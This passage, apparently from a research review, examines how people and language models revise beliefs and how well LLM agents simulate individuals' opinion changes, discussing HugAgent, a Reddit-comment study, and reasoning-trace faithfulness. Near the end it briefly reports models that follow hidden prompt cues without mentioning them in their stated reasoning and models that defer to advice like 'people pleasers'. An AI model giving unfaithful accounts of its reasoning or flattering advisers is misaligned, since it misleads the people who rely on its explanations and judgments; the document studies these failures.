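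Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn found the reverse, a recency effect, when people judged a claim again after each piece of mixed evidence. Their 1992 model explains why. In a simplified version, a belief *s* runs from 0 to 1. Evidence for the claim closes a fraction *a* of the distance to 1, and evidence against it removes the same fraction of *s*:

evidence for: *s* becomes *s* + *a*(1 − *s*)

evidence against: *s* becomes *s* − *as*

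If *s* and *a* are both 0.5, favourable then unfavourable evidence moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.375. In the opposite order, the belief moves from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.625. The second piece of evidence has more effect because the first leaves the belief further to move. Researchers have repeatedly found order effects, but their direction depends on the procedure, so a human-like agent would have to show primacy in some conditions and recency in others.

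People also hold on to beliefs after learning that the evidence for them was false, an effect called belief perseverance. In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them made-up scores. Even after learning that the scores were made up, people given high scores rated their ability higher than people given low scores. *Enhancing misinformation correction* distinguishes belief perseverance from a related effect, in which people read several reports about an event, learn that one was wrong, and still rely on it when they explain what happened.

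Both effects have appeared in many studies, but a good enough correction can remove most of the false belief. In *Unringing the bell*, 52% of participants in a false-memory study believed that an invented event had happened to them, but only 6.8% did after researchers explained the deception. According to *Debriefing works*, the explanation has to address the particular falsehood, and a general one is usually not enough. An agent that never stops relying on withdrawn evidence would therefore be as unlike people as one that always stops at once.

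The evidence that people respond more to good news than to bad is more disputed. In the standard task, a participant estimates her chance of suffering something like card fraud, sees the actual rate for people like her, and estimates again. Many studies report that people change their estimates more when the actual rate is lower than they first estimated than when it is higher.

Critics argue that the method itself produces this asymmetry. Among them, Burton and colleagues reported finding it even for neutral events, where neither direction is good news. Garrett and Sharot (2023), who have long defended the original effect, tested 100 new participants in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* and found no such asymmetry. The original effect also has independent support. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* (Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues, 2022)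 found that healthy participants updated more after good news about negative events, while people with depression did not. Its results for positive events were inconclusive.

Even where optimistic bias appears, it can be small and far from universal. In *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, 47.2% of about 600 participants gave more weight to good news, but 32.7% gave more weight to bad news. An agent with the average bias would have the opposite bias to about a third of these people.

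### How language models update

Researchers usually treat the probabilities a language model gives when asked as its beliefs, and *BASIL* (2025) makes this explicit. Some earlier tests used plain conclusions instead. Belief-R (2024) added a premise to a short argument and checked whether the model dropped the conclusion when it should and kept it otherwise. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models updated more consistently with Bayes' rule. Mu and colleagues saw similar progress on the bingo-cage task. GPT-3.5 did clearly worse than people, GPT-4o slightly better, and OpenAI's o1 was close to perfect.

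Current models can solve problems like Edwards's almost exactly. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that nine of ten model configurations combined the evidence in an urn-and-chips task correctly to within rounding. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models estimate a probability from past cases. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors when the cases had at most one relevant feature, but errors appeared in harder versions with up to five.

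Reasoning greatly affects how accurately a model updates its beliefs. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models the results of experiments on invented proteins and asked which of eight classes each protein belonged to. The models' probabilities soon diverged from the correct ones without reasoning, but newer models were nearly exact with it. When the calculation was too hard to do by formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a program to approximate it. Turning reasoning off may make an agent less rational, but there is no reason to expect its errors to resemble a person's.

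Filbry and colleagues also asked for probabilities of related events, such as whether a film's rating would pass various thresholds. When they asked about each event in a separate conversation, the answers contradicted one another more than half the time for almost every model and type of question. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many simulations put each survey question to an agent in a new conversation, so if the agent's answer changes after the landlord's promise, researchers need repeated runs to check that the promise caused the change.

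Models are much less accurate when the evidence is messy. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, showed models real findings from biology, one at a time, and asked how likely a related hypothesis was to be true. They compared the size of each update with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. A score of 1 means the updates were the right size on average, and a lower score means they were too large. Every model scored below 1, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. On the same scale, someone who says 0.75 in Edwards's problem would score about 3. The models therefore overreacted, whereas people underreact to the chips in Edwards's problem. However, biological findings are harder to weigh than chips, and no people took the biology test.

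The order of evidence can affect models too. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave a model the same observations in different orders and found that its estimates could differ, while a standard statistical method reached the same estimate whatever the order. In *Ask WhAI* (2025), the beliefs of an agent playing a paediatrician depended on the order in which it consulted other specialists. These results show that models depart from Bayes' rule. To show that they depart from it in the way people do, researchers would have to find primacy and recency effects under the same conditions as in people.

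The clearest contrast with people comes from withdrawn evidence. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. All the models chose correctly at first. In one version, B had both priority and the highest score, and the researchers then withdrew the statement that B had priority. B was still the right answer because it had the highest score, but the models were now right only 46.7% of the time. When B did not have the highest score, so that the answer should change after the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time.

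In AGM's terms, the withdrawal is a contraction that removes one reason for choosing B and leaves the other in place. The models often responded as if someone had told them B was the wrong choice. This is almost the opposite of belief perseverance, in which people keep a conclusion that has lost its support. Letting the models write out brief reasoning raised the 46.7% to 74.5%, while instructions to check the remaining evidence helped only a little. The largest of these models had 32 billion parameters, so the leading models may do better.

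### Models that expect people to be rational

A model could update its own beliefs rationally and still predict that people won't. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models' predictions of people on thousands of choices between gambles. People's choices correlated at 0.48 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions correlated with that strategy at 0.94. Its predictions came closer to people's real choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would do.

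These models are old, and choosing a gamble differs from revising a belief. But the hyper-rational twins in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* had a similar bias. They also tended to show perfect knowledge, unlike the people they represented.

Observers may not notice that an agent is too rational, because people expect others to be rational. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to infer someone's preferences from their choices, its inferences correlated with people's at 0.97. An overly rational agent could therefore get high ratings for believability.

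Prompts can bring some human errors back. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), models instructed to act like humans reproduced people's biases accurately, but mostly failed to reproduce how a more complex preceding conversation affected those biases. This suggests that the models had learned which mistakes people make, but not when people make them.

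### Choosing a standard

Bayes' rule is the right standard for a claim that an agent weighs evidence well. A landlord who wants to know whether cameras reduce theft should prefer the agent that answers 0.97 in Edwards's problem. AGM suits a claim that an agent keeps its beliefs consistent when someone corrects it. But if the landlord wants to know how tenants will respond to his promise about footage, he should compare the agents with real tenants.

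A benchmark that accepts only one revision as correct cannot show whether an agent changes its beliefs as people do. Suppose the correct answer is a probability of 0.97, but a typical person answers 0.75. An agent that also answers 0.75 gets a lower score than one that answers 0.97, so developers who train agents to raise the score will make them less like people. Changing the correct answer to 0.75 would only reward agents for matching the average, which may not be any individual's answer.

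There is no single rational response to the landlord's promise. Suppose two tenants both put the probability that he is honest at 0.5. One believes that dishonest landlords make such promises as often as honest ones, so her likelihood ratio is 1 and her estimate should stay the same. The other believes that honest landlords make them twice as often, so his estimate should rise to 0.67. Both tenants have followed Bayes' rule. Their support for the cameras also depends on how much they value privacy, which the rule does not determine.

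Testing human-likeness therefore requires a record of how particular people changed their minds after the same intervention. HugAgent and *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) both provide one. Where a rational answer exists, it is still a useful reference point. If a person changes her belief a third as much as Bayes' rule requires in one problem and half as much in another, an agent that simulates her should do the same.

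## Comparing agents' belief changes with those of the people they simulate

Two experiments recorded how particular people changed their minds and then had language models predict each person's change. In HugAgent, Li and colleagues had people rate a policy again under a new condition, such as a two-day limit on keeping camera footage. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, from July 2026, Sebastian Pohl and colleagues had people rate their opinion again after reading three comments by strangers. Li and colleagues describe models' opinions as too resistant to change, whereas Pohl and colleagues found that models' opinions change more often than people's do.

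### How HugAgent records a change of belief

Li and colleagues recruited more than 120 people online and kept 54 who passed their quality checks. The topics were universal healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning rules that would allow taller apartment buildings. Participants used the same scales as the tenant, rating their support on a ten-point scale and their reasons on a five-point scale.

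The participants then imagined new conditions and gave new ratings for each one. These conditions included universal healthcare saving their household $3,000 a year, local boards controlling the cameras, and rents falling by 10 to 15% after a zoning change. The chatbot that builds belief graphs also interviewed the participants, who answered 8 to 20 questions by thinking aloud or typing.

The benchmark has two kinds of item. The 356 *belief-state items* are questions about whether a person thinks one thing increases or reduces another, such as whether more reliable technology would raise support for cameras. A language model found the relevant answers in the interviews and used them to write these questions and work out the correct responses. The 1,386 *update items* are questions about the rating the person gave under a new condition, either for the policy or for one of the reasons. The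 tested model receives the person's background and interview and answers each item separately.

Li and colleagues score belief-state items by the share of correct answers. They use four measures for updates:

- *Accuracy* is the share of predicted ratings that come close enough to the person's, which means within 2 points on the ten-point scale or 1 point on the five-point scale.
- *Average error* is the mean distance between the predicted and actual ratings, converted to a five-point scale.
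- *Directional accuracy* combines whether the model knew that a rating would change with whether it got the direction right.
- The *average-to-individual score* combines these three with accuracy on belief-state items. It is 0 for random guessing and 100 for people who repeat the task.

The accuracy measure is lenient. On the five-point scale, an agent that always answers 3 counts as correct whenever the person answers 2, 3 or 4.

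### How close the models came

The figures below come from the 2026 revision, which Li and colleagues presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP. They also tested GPT-5-mini, o3-mini, two Gemini models, DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Qwen, though stronger models have appeared since.

| Source of the predictions | Update accuracy | Average error | Directional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
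| The same people two weeks later | 85.7% | 0.68 | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.6% | 1.18 | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.6% | 1.24 | 79.6% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 67.1% | 1.17 | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 63.1% | 1.29 | 82.3% |
| Smallville-style agent | 58.2% | 1.40 | 76.1% |
| Most common answer | 58.2% | 2.54 | 17.9% |
| Random guess | 43.1% | 1.88 | 46.7% |

On belief updates, Claude Sonnet 4.5 closes about 38% of the gap between always giving the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. On belief-state items, the most common answer is right 65.8% of the time, the best system 77.6% and people 84.8%, so the best system closes about 62% of the gap. The models therefore still do worse on updates after allowing for how easy each task is to guess.

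The human score, which serves as the test-retest ceiling, comes from only 13 people. Eighteen participants repeated the tasks after 14 days, and Li and colleagues dropped five whose demographic answers were inconsistent. The 95% interval for the remaining 13 (80.9% to 90.4%) is well above the interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (64.4% to 72.7%), so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in who took part. But people who describe their background consistently may also be more consistent in their opinions, so the ceiling for all 54 participants could be somewhat lower.

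Li and colleagues built the Smallville-style agent by having Qwen2.5-32B write three reflections on each interview and consult them when answering. The Smallville agents also use reflections, but unlike them, this agent has no growing memory and makes no plans. The reflections didn't help, since the same model scored 59.0% without them. The agent is only as accurate as the baseline that always gives the most common answer.

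The agent looks much better than that baseline on the other two measures, but neither comparison is reliable. The baseline's average error of 2.54 is too high for its accuracy. Even if 58.2% of its answers were 1 point off and the rest missed by the maximum of 4 points, the average would be only about 2.25, so the two figures probably come from different calculations. Its very low directional accuracy may just result from how that measure works.

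The models' scores also depend heavily on the tolerance. When Li and colleagues counted only exact matches, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 27.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead with 35.7%. Every system predicted people's positions more accurately than the weights they gave their reasons. The Smallville-style agent scored 72.9% on positions and 53.3% on weights. The tolerance makes weights easier to guess than positions, so it doesn't explain this difference. Depending on the person's answer, a random guess falls within the tolerance 40 to 60% of the time on the five-point scale used for weights, and 30 to 50% of the time on the ten-point scale used for positions.

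### Detecting a change and getting its direction

Directional accuracy has two parts:

directional accuracy = 0.3 × change detection + 0.7 × direction inference

*Change detection* is the share of cases in which the model is right about whether the person's rating changed. *Direction inference* is the share in which it gets the direction right, counting only cases where both the person's rating and the model's changed. On healthcare, GPT-4o scored 49.36% on change detection and 88.89% on direction inference:

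0.3 × 49.36 + 0.7 × 88.89 = 77.03

People who repeated the healthcare task scored 80% on change detection and 96.7% on direction inference. GPT-4o was therefore much closer to them in predicting the direction of a change than in predicting whether a belief would change. The gap between the two scores was even wider for Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 33.2% on change detection and 84.3% on direction inference.

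The direction of a belief change is often easy to guess without knowing the person. Most people who change their minds about a policy after learning that it would cut their rent or save them $3,000 will probably become more favourable to it. GPT-4o's directional accuracy was 75.6% with only demographic details and 82.3% with the interview and survey answers. High directional accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model understands a particular person.

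Li and colleagues interpret the low scores on change detection as a sign that models keep a person's earlier view when they should revise it. However, the measure counts missing a real change the same way as predicting a change that didn't happen.

Suppose 40 out of 100 tenants change their rating after the landlord's promise and 60 don't. One agent predicts a change for only 10 tenants, all of whom do change. It is right about those 10 and the 60 who don't change, so it scores 70%. Another agent predicts a change for all 40 who change and for 30 who don't. It is right about the 40 and the other 30 who don't change, so it also scores 70%.

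The score of the baseline that gives the most common answer suggests how often people really changed their ratings. If this baseline always predicted no change, it would get no credit for direction, and its directional accuracy of 17.9% would come entirely from change detection. People would then have kept their ratings in about 60% of cases (0.179 ÷ 0.3), and an agent that never changed its rating would score 60% on change detection. Averaged over the three topics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 57% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 59%. Models that change their ratings too rarely could get scores like these, but so could models that change them too often or at the wrong moments.

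The sample is also small. The published percentages are consistent with totals of 47 items for healthcare, 24 for cameras and 21 for zoning, so the directional scores probably cover only 92 of the 1,386 predictions.

### Giving the model the wrong interview

A model might simulate a person well because it has learned something about them, or just because the interview it was given contains useful information about the topic. To separate these possibilities, Li and colleagues gave models either an interview with someone else on the same topic or an interview with the same person on a different topic.

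| Information given to the model | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own interview on the topic | 63.1% | 59.0% |
| The person's own interview on another topic | 44.6% | 33.1% |
| Another person's interview on the topic | 39.3% | 38.2% |
| Demographic details only | 39.8% | 32.1% |

The *cross-person control* shows that it matters whose interview the model receives. GPT-4o was about as accurate with someone else's interview as with demographic details alone. Someone else's interview helped Qwen a little, perhaps because it revealed which considerations people tend to raise about the topic, but the person's own interview helped far more.

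The cross-topic control shows that little of this knowledge carries over from one topic to another. For instance, a person's interview about healthcare did little to help the models predict her ratings of cameras. Li and colleagues conclude that the models match associations within a topic and don't form a consistent picture of how someone reasons.

That conclusion is plausible, but the control can't establish it, because people's views on one topic may not reveal much about their views on another. A tenant who supports universal healthcare could take either side on cameras. To find out how much a model could learn from an interview on a different topic, researchers would need a benchmark, such as predictions by people who had read the same interview.

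Li and colleagues argue that some values carry over between topics. One participant opposed taller buildings for fear that poorer neighbours would bring crime, and supported cameras to prevent crime. But the same participant distrusted government in healthcare and housing and not in policing. Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's accuracy under different interview conditions for four participants, and the results varied widely. For one participant, accuracy was 91.7% with an interview on the right topic, 83.9% with one on another topic and 39.0% with neither. For another, the figures were 42.1%, 30.0% and 30.0%. An interview on a different topic can therefore greatly improve predictions for one person without improving them for another.

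The loss may also have a simpler cause. The full information about a person includes survey answers as well as the interview. If those answers include the person's original ratings on the topic, a model can do fairly well by repeating them, since many people leave their ratings unchanged. A model given material from another topic has no such ratings to repeat. Li and colleagues do not report the accuracy of an agent that only repeats each person's earlier ratings. That comparison would show how much of the models' success comes from copying.

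Giving agents the person's whole interview instead of five questions and answers raised accuracy on belief-state items by about 5 points but changed accuracy on belief updates by no more than 1 point. In a test with interviews about cameras, replacing everything after the first seven answers with chat about the weather did not reduce accuracy, but removing those seven answers reduced it greatly. People seem to state their decisive reasons early and then elaborate on them.

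### Three comments from Reddit

Pohl and colleagues studied how people revised their opinions after reading real arguments. Their 391 participants were representative of the UK population in gender, age and ethnicity. The topics were universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), read three comments from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and rated the statement again. They also ranked the comments by how convincing they found them.

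Half of the participants saw each statement in a negated form, such as "There should be no Universal Basic Income." Each participant read a randomly assigned set of comments that leaned for the proposal, leaned against it or was fairly neutral. Across the three topics, participants gave 1,173 pairs of ratings from before and after reading.

Six models then simulated each participant. They received the person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and actual starting position, and the same three comments. The table compares the simulated final positions with the real ones. *Bias* is the person's final position minus the agent's, averaged over everyone, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. *Average error* is the average size of the errors, regardless of direction.

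| Model | Bias | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama's bias was statistically significant. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest bias but the second-largest average error, so it made large mistakes about individuals that happened to balance out.

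In all six models, the agents' final positions were distributed differently from people's, generally with too many neutral answers and too few strong ones. The agents also changed position more often than people did, but the size of their changes varied less. For example, if six of ten tenants keep their position and four move by 2 points, the average change is 0.8. If nine of the ten agents simulating them move by 1 point, the average is 0.9. The averages are close, but a landlord who relied on these agents would expect to shift nearly every tenant slightly, when he would actually persuade four and leave six unmoved.

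The models could not predict which comments people found convincing. Pohl and colleagues measured agreement by checking, for each pair of comments, whether the person and the agent ranked them in the same order. The score is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if they are opposite and 0 on average if they are unrelated. The six models' averages ranged from −0.04 to 0.02. Each model tended to favour the same comments whichever persona it had, whereas people disagreed with one another about them.

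That disagreement may make a perfect score impossible. The participants did not rank the comments a second time, so the test-retest ceiling for this measure is unknown. Even so, agreement near zero means that the agents revised their positions without showing that they could identify which arguments had moved the person.

### Why finding no difference does not show a match

Pohl and colleagues detected no systematic bias in five of the six models. Those five may still be biased, because a test can miss a real bias if the data are too noisy.

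Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a bias of −0.058 with a *p*-value of 0.058, meaning that a bias at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time by chance if the model had none. These two figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.12 to 0. Claude's bias could therefore be as large as Llama's, which was 0.12 and counted as significant, but in the opposite direction.

The usual correction for running several tests makes the problem worse. Pohl and colleagues tested six models, so they required a *p*-value below about 0.0083 instead of 0.05. The lower threshold reduces false alarms, but it also makes success easier when researchers hope to find no difference. GPT-5.2, with a *p*-value of 0.017, passed at the corrected threshold but would have failed at 0.05.

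To show that a model matches people, researchers would need an equivalence test, in which they decide in advance how large a bias they can tolerate and then check whether the whole interval lies within that limit. With a limit of 0.1 points, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash would pass by the same rough calculation, but Claude would not.

Even a pass would apply only to the overall average, where opposite errors can cancel out. On basic income, people who saw the statement in favour lowered their support by 0.43 points, and those who saw the one against lowered theirs by 0.36. Gemini's agents lowered theirs by 0.54 and 0.05 respectively. They changed slightly too much in the first group and hardly at all in the second, although the model's bias across the whole experiment was almost zero.

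The average errors are hard to interpret as well, because the main paper has no "no change" baseline. An agent that ignored the comments and repeated each person's starting position would be wrong by exactly the amount that the person moved, so its average error would equal the average size of people's changes. Suppose that 55% of people stayed put, 30% moved by 1 point, 10% by 2 and 5% by 3. The agent's average error would be:

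0.30 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.65

These percentages are invented, but they give the changes a standard deviation of 0.85, close to the 0.87 that Pohl and colleagues report. If the real changes were similar, an agent that never changed its mind would do about as well as Gemini 3 Flash and better than the other five models. Pohl and colleagues have released their data, so anyone can calculate that agent's actual error. Without that figure, we can't tell from the models' errors whether they predicted any of the changes or mostly benefited from knowing each person's initial belief.

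### When agents supply their own starting opinions

Many simulations do not have people's real starting positions, so Pohl and colleagues repeated the experiment without them. Each model first predicted a participant's opinion from the rest of the persona, then was given the comments and updated its prediction. All six models produced the wrong distribution of starting positions, again with too few strong opinions, and they all now had a significant bias in their final positions.

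Demographic and personality details also did little to help the agents simulate belief changes. When Pohl and colleagues removed these details from three models' personas but kept the starting positions, the bias did not consistently grow or shrink. The details predicted very little about how the participants themselves changed their minds in response to the comments, so an agent had little to gain from knowing a person's age or conscientiousness.

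The researchers warn of what they call *simulation drift*. In a simulated debate, agents read one another's messages, update their opinions and write new messages, often for many rounds. Even if the agents start with real people's opinions, each later round starts with the opinions produced by the last, so small errors can accumulate until those opinions are no longer realistic. For example, if each round pulled the agents an extra 10% of the way towards neutral, after ten rounds they would be only 35% as far from neutral as when they started (0.9¹⁰).

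Drift is a reasonable prediction, but the experiment covered only one round. To test for drift, researchers would have to follow people and their agents through several rounds of the same debate. The experiment also doesn't show that models update less well from unrealistic starting points. An agent that starts with an inaccurate belief can make the same change as the person it simulates and still end with an inaccurate belief.

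*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) repeated an established experiment on how beliefs change in a social network, using 12 models, and found similar weaknesses. The models failed to reproduce people's initial beliefs and conformed to their neighbours more than people did. This excess conformity could grow from round to round, as each agent moves towards neighbours that are also moving towards it.

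### Whether newer models do better

The leading models of late 2026 may not do much better in either experiment. In HugAgent, GPT-5-mini was less accurate on updates than the older GPT-4o. Pohl and colleagues found that the lightweight Gemini 3 Flash had a smaller average error than the larger Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

Pohl and colleagues also tested the open-weight Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, and the larger models in these families generally had smaller errors. The best scores were 0.69 for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 and 0.78 for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, but neither beat Gemini 3 Flash. Whether a model had a significant bias did not depend on its size.

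The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant may even make it worse at imitating people. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a study that found this effect using records of experiments with about 208,000 participants. The effect grew with each generation of models. Pohl and colleagues looked for such an effect at successive stages of training in the OLMo 3 family and found no general trend. Belief updating could be an exception, since the larger study covers many more kinds of behaviour, or one family of models may not be enough to reveal the pattern.

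### Too reluctant or too ready to change

If both groups' results are correct, models' beliefs change too rarely when they are prompted to imagine a new condition and too often when they are given arguments to read. Neither experiment tested why, so the explanations below are inferences.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Pohl and colleagues counted how often people and agents changed position, so they have direct evidence that the agents changed more often. Li and colleagues infer from low change-detection scores that their agents were reluctant to change, but agents that change too readily could also get low scores. Their models may have had the same fault as those in the Reddit study.

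The two tasks also differ in whether the proposal changes. In HugAgent, a tenant who hears that footage will be kept for only two days is judging a changed proposal, and she can support it without revising any belief about cameras. In the Reddit study, someone who reads comments about basic income is judging the same proposal as before and has to decide whether a stranger's argument is good enough to change her mind. People might therefore change their ratings more readily in HugAgent, so the same model could appear to change its ratings too rarely there and too often in the Reddit study, compared with people. But if people in HugAgent kept their ratings about 60% of the time, as the baseline suggests, they did not change them very readily.

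Differences in the rating scales could have a similar effect. On a ten-point scale, a person may answer 6 one minute and 7 the next without changing her mind, and HugAgent counts that as a change. Li and colleagues also ran their models at a temperature of 0.1, which keeps randomness low, while Pohl and colleagues used 0.7. The participants' ratings in HugAgent may therefore have fluctuated more than the models'.

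The prompts probably matter too. In the Reddit study, the model saw the person's starting position and had to give a final position and a reason for the change of belief. Pohl and colleagues suggest that models trained to follow instructions tend to take actions that the prompt mentions, though they did not test this. HugAgent presents each item separately, and its formula compares the model's new rating with the model's own earlier rating instead of the person's.

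The same language model can look stubborn or too easily swayed, depending on whether it sees its earlier answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a model was biased towards its first choice when it could see that choice. When the researchers hid it, opposing advice changed the model's confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule required, while supporting advice changed it by about the right amount.

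Differences between the models are a less likely explanation, because both experiments tested Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 Mini. Llama had the highest average-to-individual score in HugAgent but the largest error and the only significant bias in the Reddit study. A model that does well at one kind of belief change may therefore do poorly at the other.

Other research more often finds that models are too easily swayed. Pohl and colleagues cite Rieger and Roesler (2026), *ChatGPT is a people pleaser, especially when taking human vs. AI advice*, in which people and agents made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. The agents moved towards the advice far more readily than people did, varied less and rarely kept their original estimate. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, weak cues slightly affected people's choices but had much larger effects on models' choices. Asking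 the models to reason step by step did not reliably fix this.

An agent can be too responsive to written advice but not responsive enough to a partner's behaviour. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), people and agents searched for rewards along a scale of increasing risk, first alone and then with a partner. Both moved towards their partners, but the agents gave their partners' interests less weight than people did. The bolder partner compromised more among people, whereas the more cautious partner compromised more among agents.

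Researchers could settle the conflict directly by giving the same people and models both tasks, with the same rating scale and the same information about starting positions. They could then report four counts for each task: changes the agent correctly predicted, changes it missed, changes it wrongly predicted, and cases where it correctly predicted no change. These counts would show whether the agent changes position less or more often than people do. Comparing it with an agent that never changes position would show whether it predicts people's changes at all.

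## Comparing the reasons agents give with the reasons people give

An agent can predict a person's final opinion without identifying what influenced it. In the experiment by Pohl and colleagues, agents came fairly close to people's final opinions but could not identify which comments people had found convincing. To find out whether an agent shares a person's reasons, researchers have to compare the reasons themselves, then decide which differences matter and how far to trust people's and models' accounts of their own thinking.

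### Representational adequacy

Kim and Boggust call a simulation representationally adequate if its agents give the reasons that the people they represent would give in the same situation. They want researchers to keep the scenario, the reasoning and the action together for every decision, whereas most benchmarks keep only the action. For the tenant, the scenario is the landlord's plan for cameras in the lobby and stairwells. Her reasoning is that recordings would invade her privacy and that she doesn't trust the landlord with them, and the action is her answer of 3.

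The reasoning can be text that the model wrote before it answered, a structured record such as a belief graph, an explanation requested afterwards, or a reconstruction from the program's logs. Kim and Boggust treat each of these as a hypothesis about the process behind the action.

A simulation is adequate for a particular claim about a particular population and scenario only if it preserves the distinctions in people's reasoning that the claim depends on. Suppose an agent simulating a tenant explains its objection to a landlord's cameras by writing "I don't want to be filmed at home." That reason is enough to support the claim that tenants object because of privacy rather than cost. But it doesn't support the claim that hiring an independent security company would win them over, because it doesn't show whether they object to being filmed by anyone or only by this landlord.

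The same agents might be inadequate for studying attitudes to cameras in the car park, where tenants may think mainly about theft. They might also represent long-standing tenants well but students on one-year leases badly. In Kim and Boggust's example, a simulation could be adequate for studying whether fear of a "leaky" audience stops teenagers from confiding online, but useless for studying their addiction to the platform.

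### Adequate, faithful, both or neither

Adequacy is how well an agent's trace matches people's reasoning, and faithfulness is how well the trace matches whatever produced the model's own answer. An agent can have either property without the other. In the table, four agents simulate the tenant, and all correctly answer 3.

| Agent's trace | Reasons it gives | What produced the answer | After the promise to delete footage |
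|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate and faithful | Privacy and mistrust | Privacy and mistrust | Moves to about 5, as she does |
| Adequate but unfaithful | Privacy and mistrust | A stereotype that renters oppose landlords | Probably stays near 3 |
| Inadequate but faithful | A higher rent | A higher rent | Stays at 3 |
| Inadequate and unfaithful | A higher rent | The same stereotype | Probably stays near 3 |

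The adequate but unfaithful agent is the most likely to mislead the landlord. Its reasons would match the tenant's in any comparison, so he would expect it to respond to his promise as she does. Kim and Boggust point out that, for such an agent, adequacy only measures how well its rationalisation matches people's reasoning.

The inadequate but faithful agent misrepresents the tenant, though a researcher can see from its trace what to correct. If the trace were also unfaithful, correcting the stated reason might not change the answer.

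An interview with the tenant can show whether a trace is adequate, but to test whether it is faithful, researchers have to change something in the model's input or reasoning. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) describes two influential methods from 2023. Miles Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues in prompts and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them. Tamera Lanham and colleagues shortened or paraphrased a model's written reasoning, or added mistakes to it, to see whether the answer changed.

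Kim and Boggust suggest doing the same with simulations by editing one reason in a trace and checking whether the agent's action changes appropriately. If someone deletes the tenant's worry about privacy and the agent still answers 3, the worry may have had no effect. But one such test isn't conclusive, because mistrust alone might keep the answer at 3.

### Model traces beside people thinking aloud

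In a think-aloud study, people say what is going through their minds as they work on a problem. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared recordings of this kind with models' traces on the same problems. (They are a different group from the one behind HugAgent.)

Their coding scheme has 28 elements taken from research on human cognition. Four are properties of valid reasoning, such as logical coherence. Five are meta-cognitive controls, which direct and monitor reasoning, including self-awareness (judging what one knows and can do) and context awareness (taking account of one's circumstances and of other people). Seven are ways of organising information, such as by sequence or by cause and effect. The remaining twelve are operations such as checking a step or dividing a problem into parts. GPT-4.1 marked the passages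 that showed each element and scored the element as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2). The researchers had refined its instructions using a pilot set of traces that two people scored.

The human data consist of 1,346 traces from 236 people. They worked on 30 problems that required no expertise: ten calculations presented as stories, ten problems to diagnose and solve, and ten cases involving several conflicting interests. Fifteen open-weight models solved each problem once, producing 450 traces. The models' traces were longer, with a median of 475 words against 326, and longer traces contain more elements. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the scores:

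adjusted score = score × log(368) ÷ log(number of words in the trace)

Here 368 is the median length of all the traces. A score of 2 in a 1,000-word trace becomes 1.71.

| Element | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.32 | 1.90 |
| Sequential organisation | 1.09 | 1.82 |
| Forward chaining (reasoning from known facts to a goal) | 1.11 | 1.69 |
| Verification of steps | 0.41 | 0.67 |
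| Self-awareness | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Context awareness | 0.62 | 0.51 |

After this adjustment, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models' traces. Self-awareness and context awareness were more common in people's, and spatial organisation was rare in both.

In one problem, a friend takes a day or two to answer texts but is attentive in person. A participant and the model Olmo-3-7B both blamed a mismatch in how the two friends communicate. The participant reasoned from personal feelings ("timely texting is important to me"), while the model analysed the situation of "the user" from outside and used more than twice as many words. Either's reasoning could support a claim about what the friends should do, but only the participant's could support a claim about why slow replies hurt.

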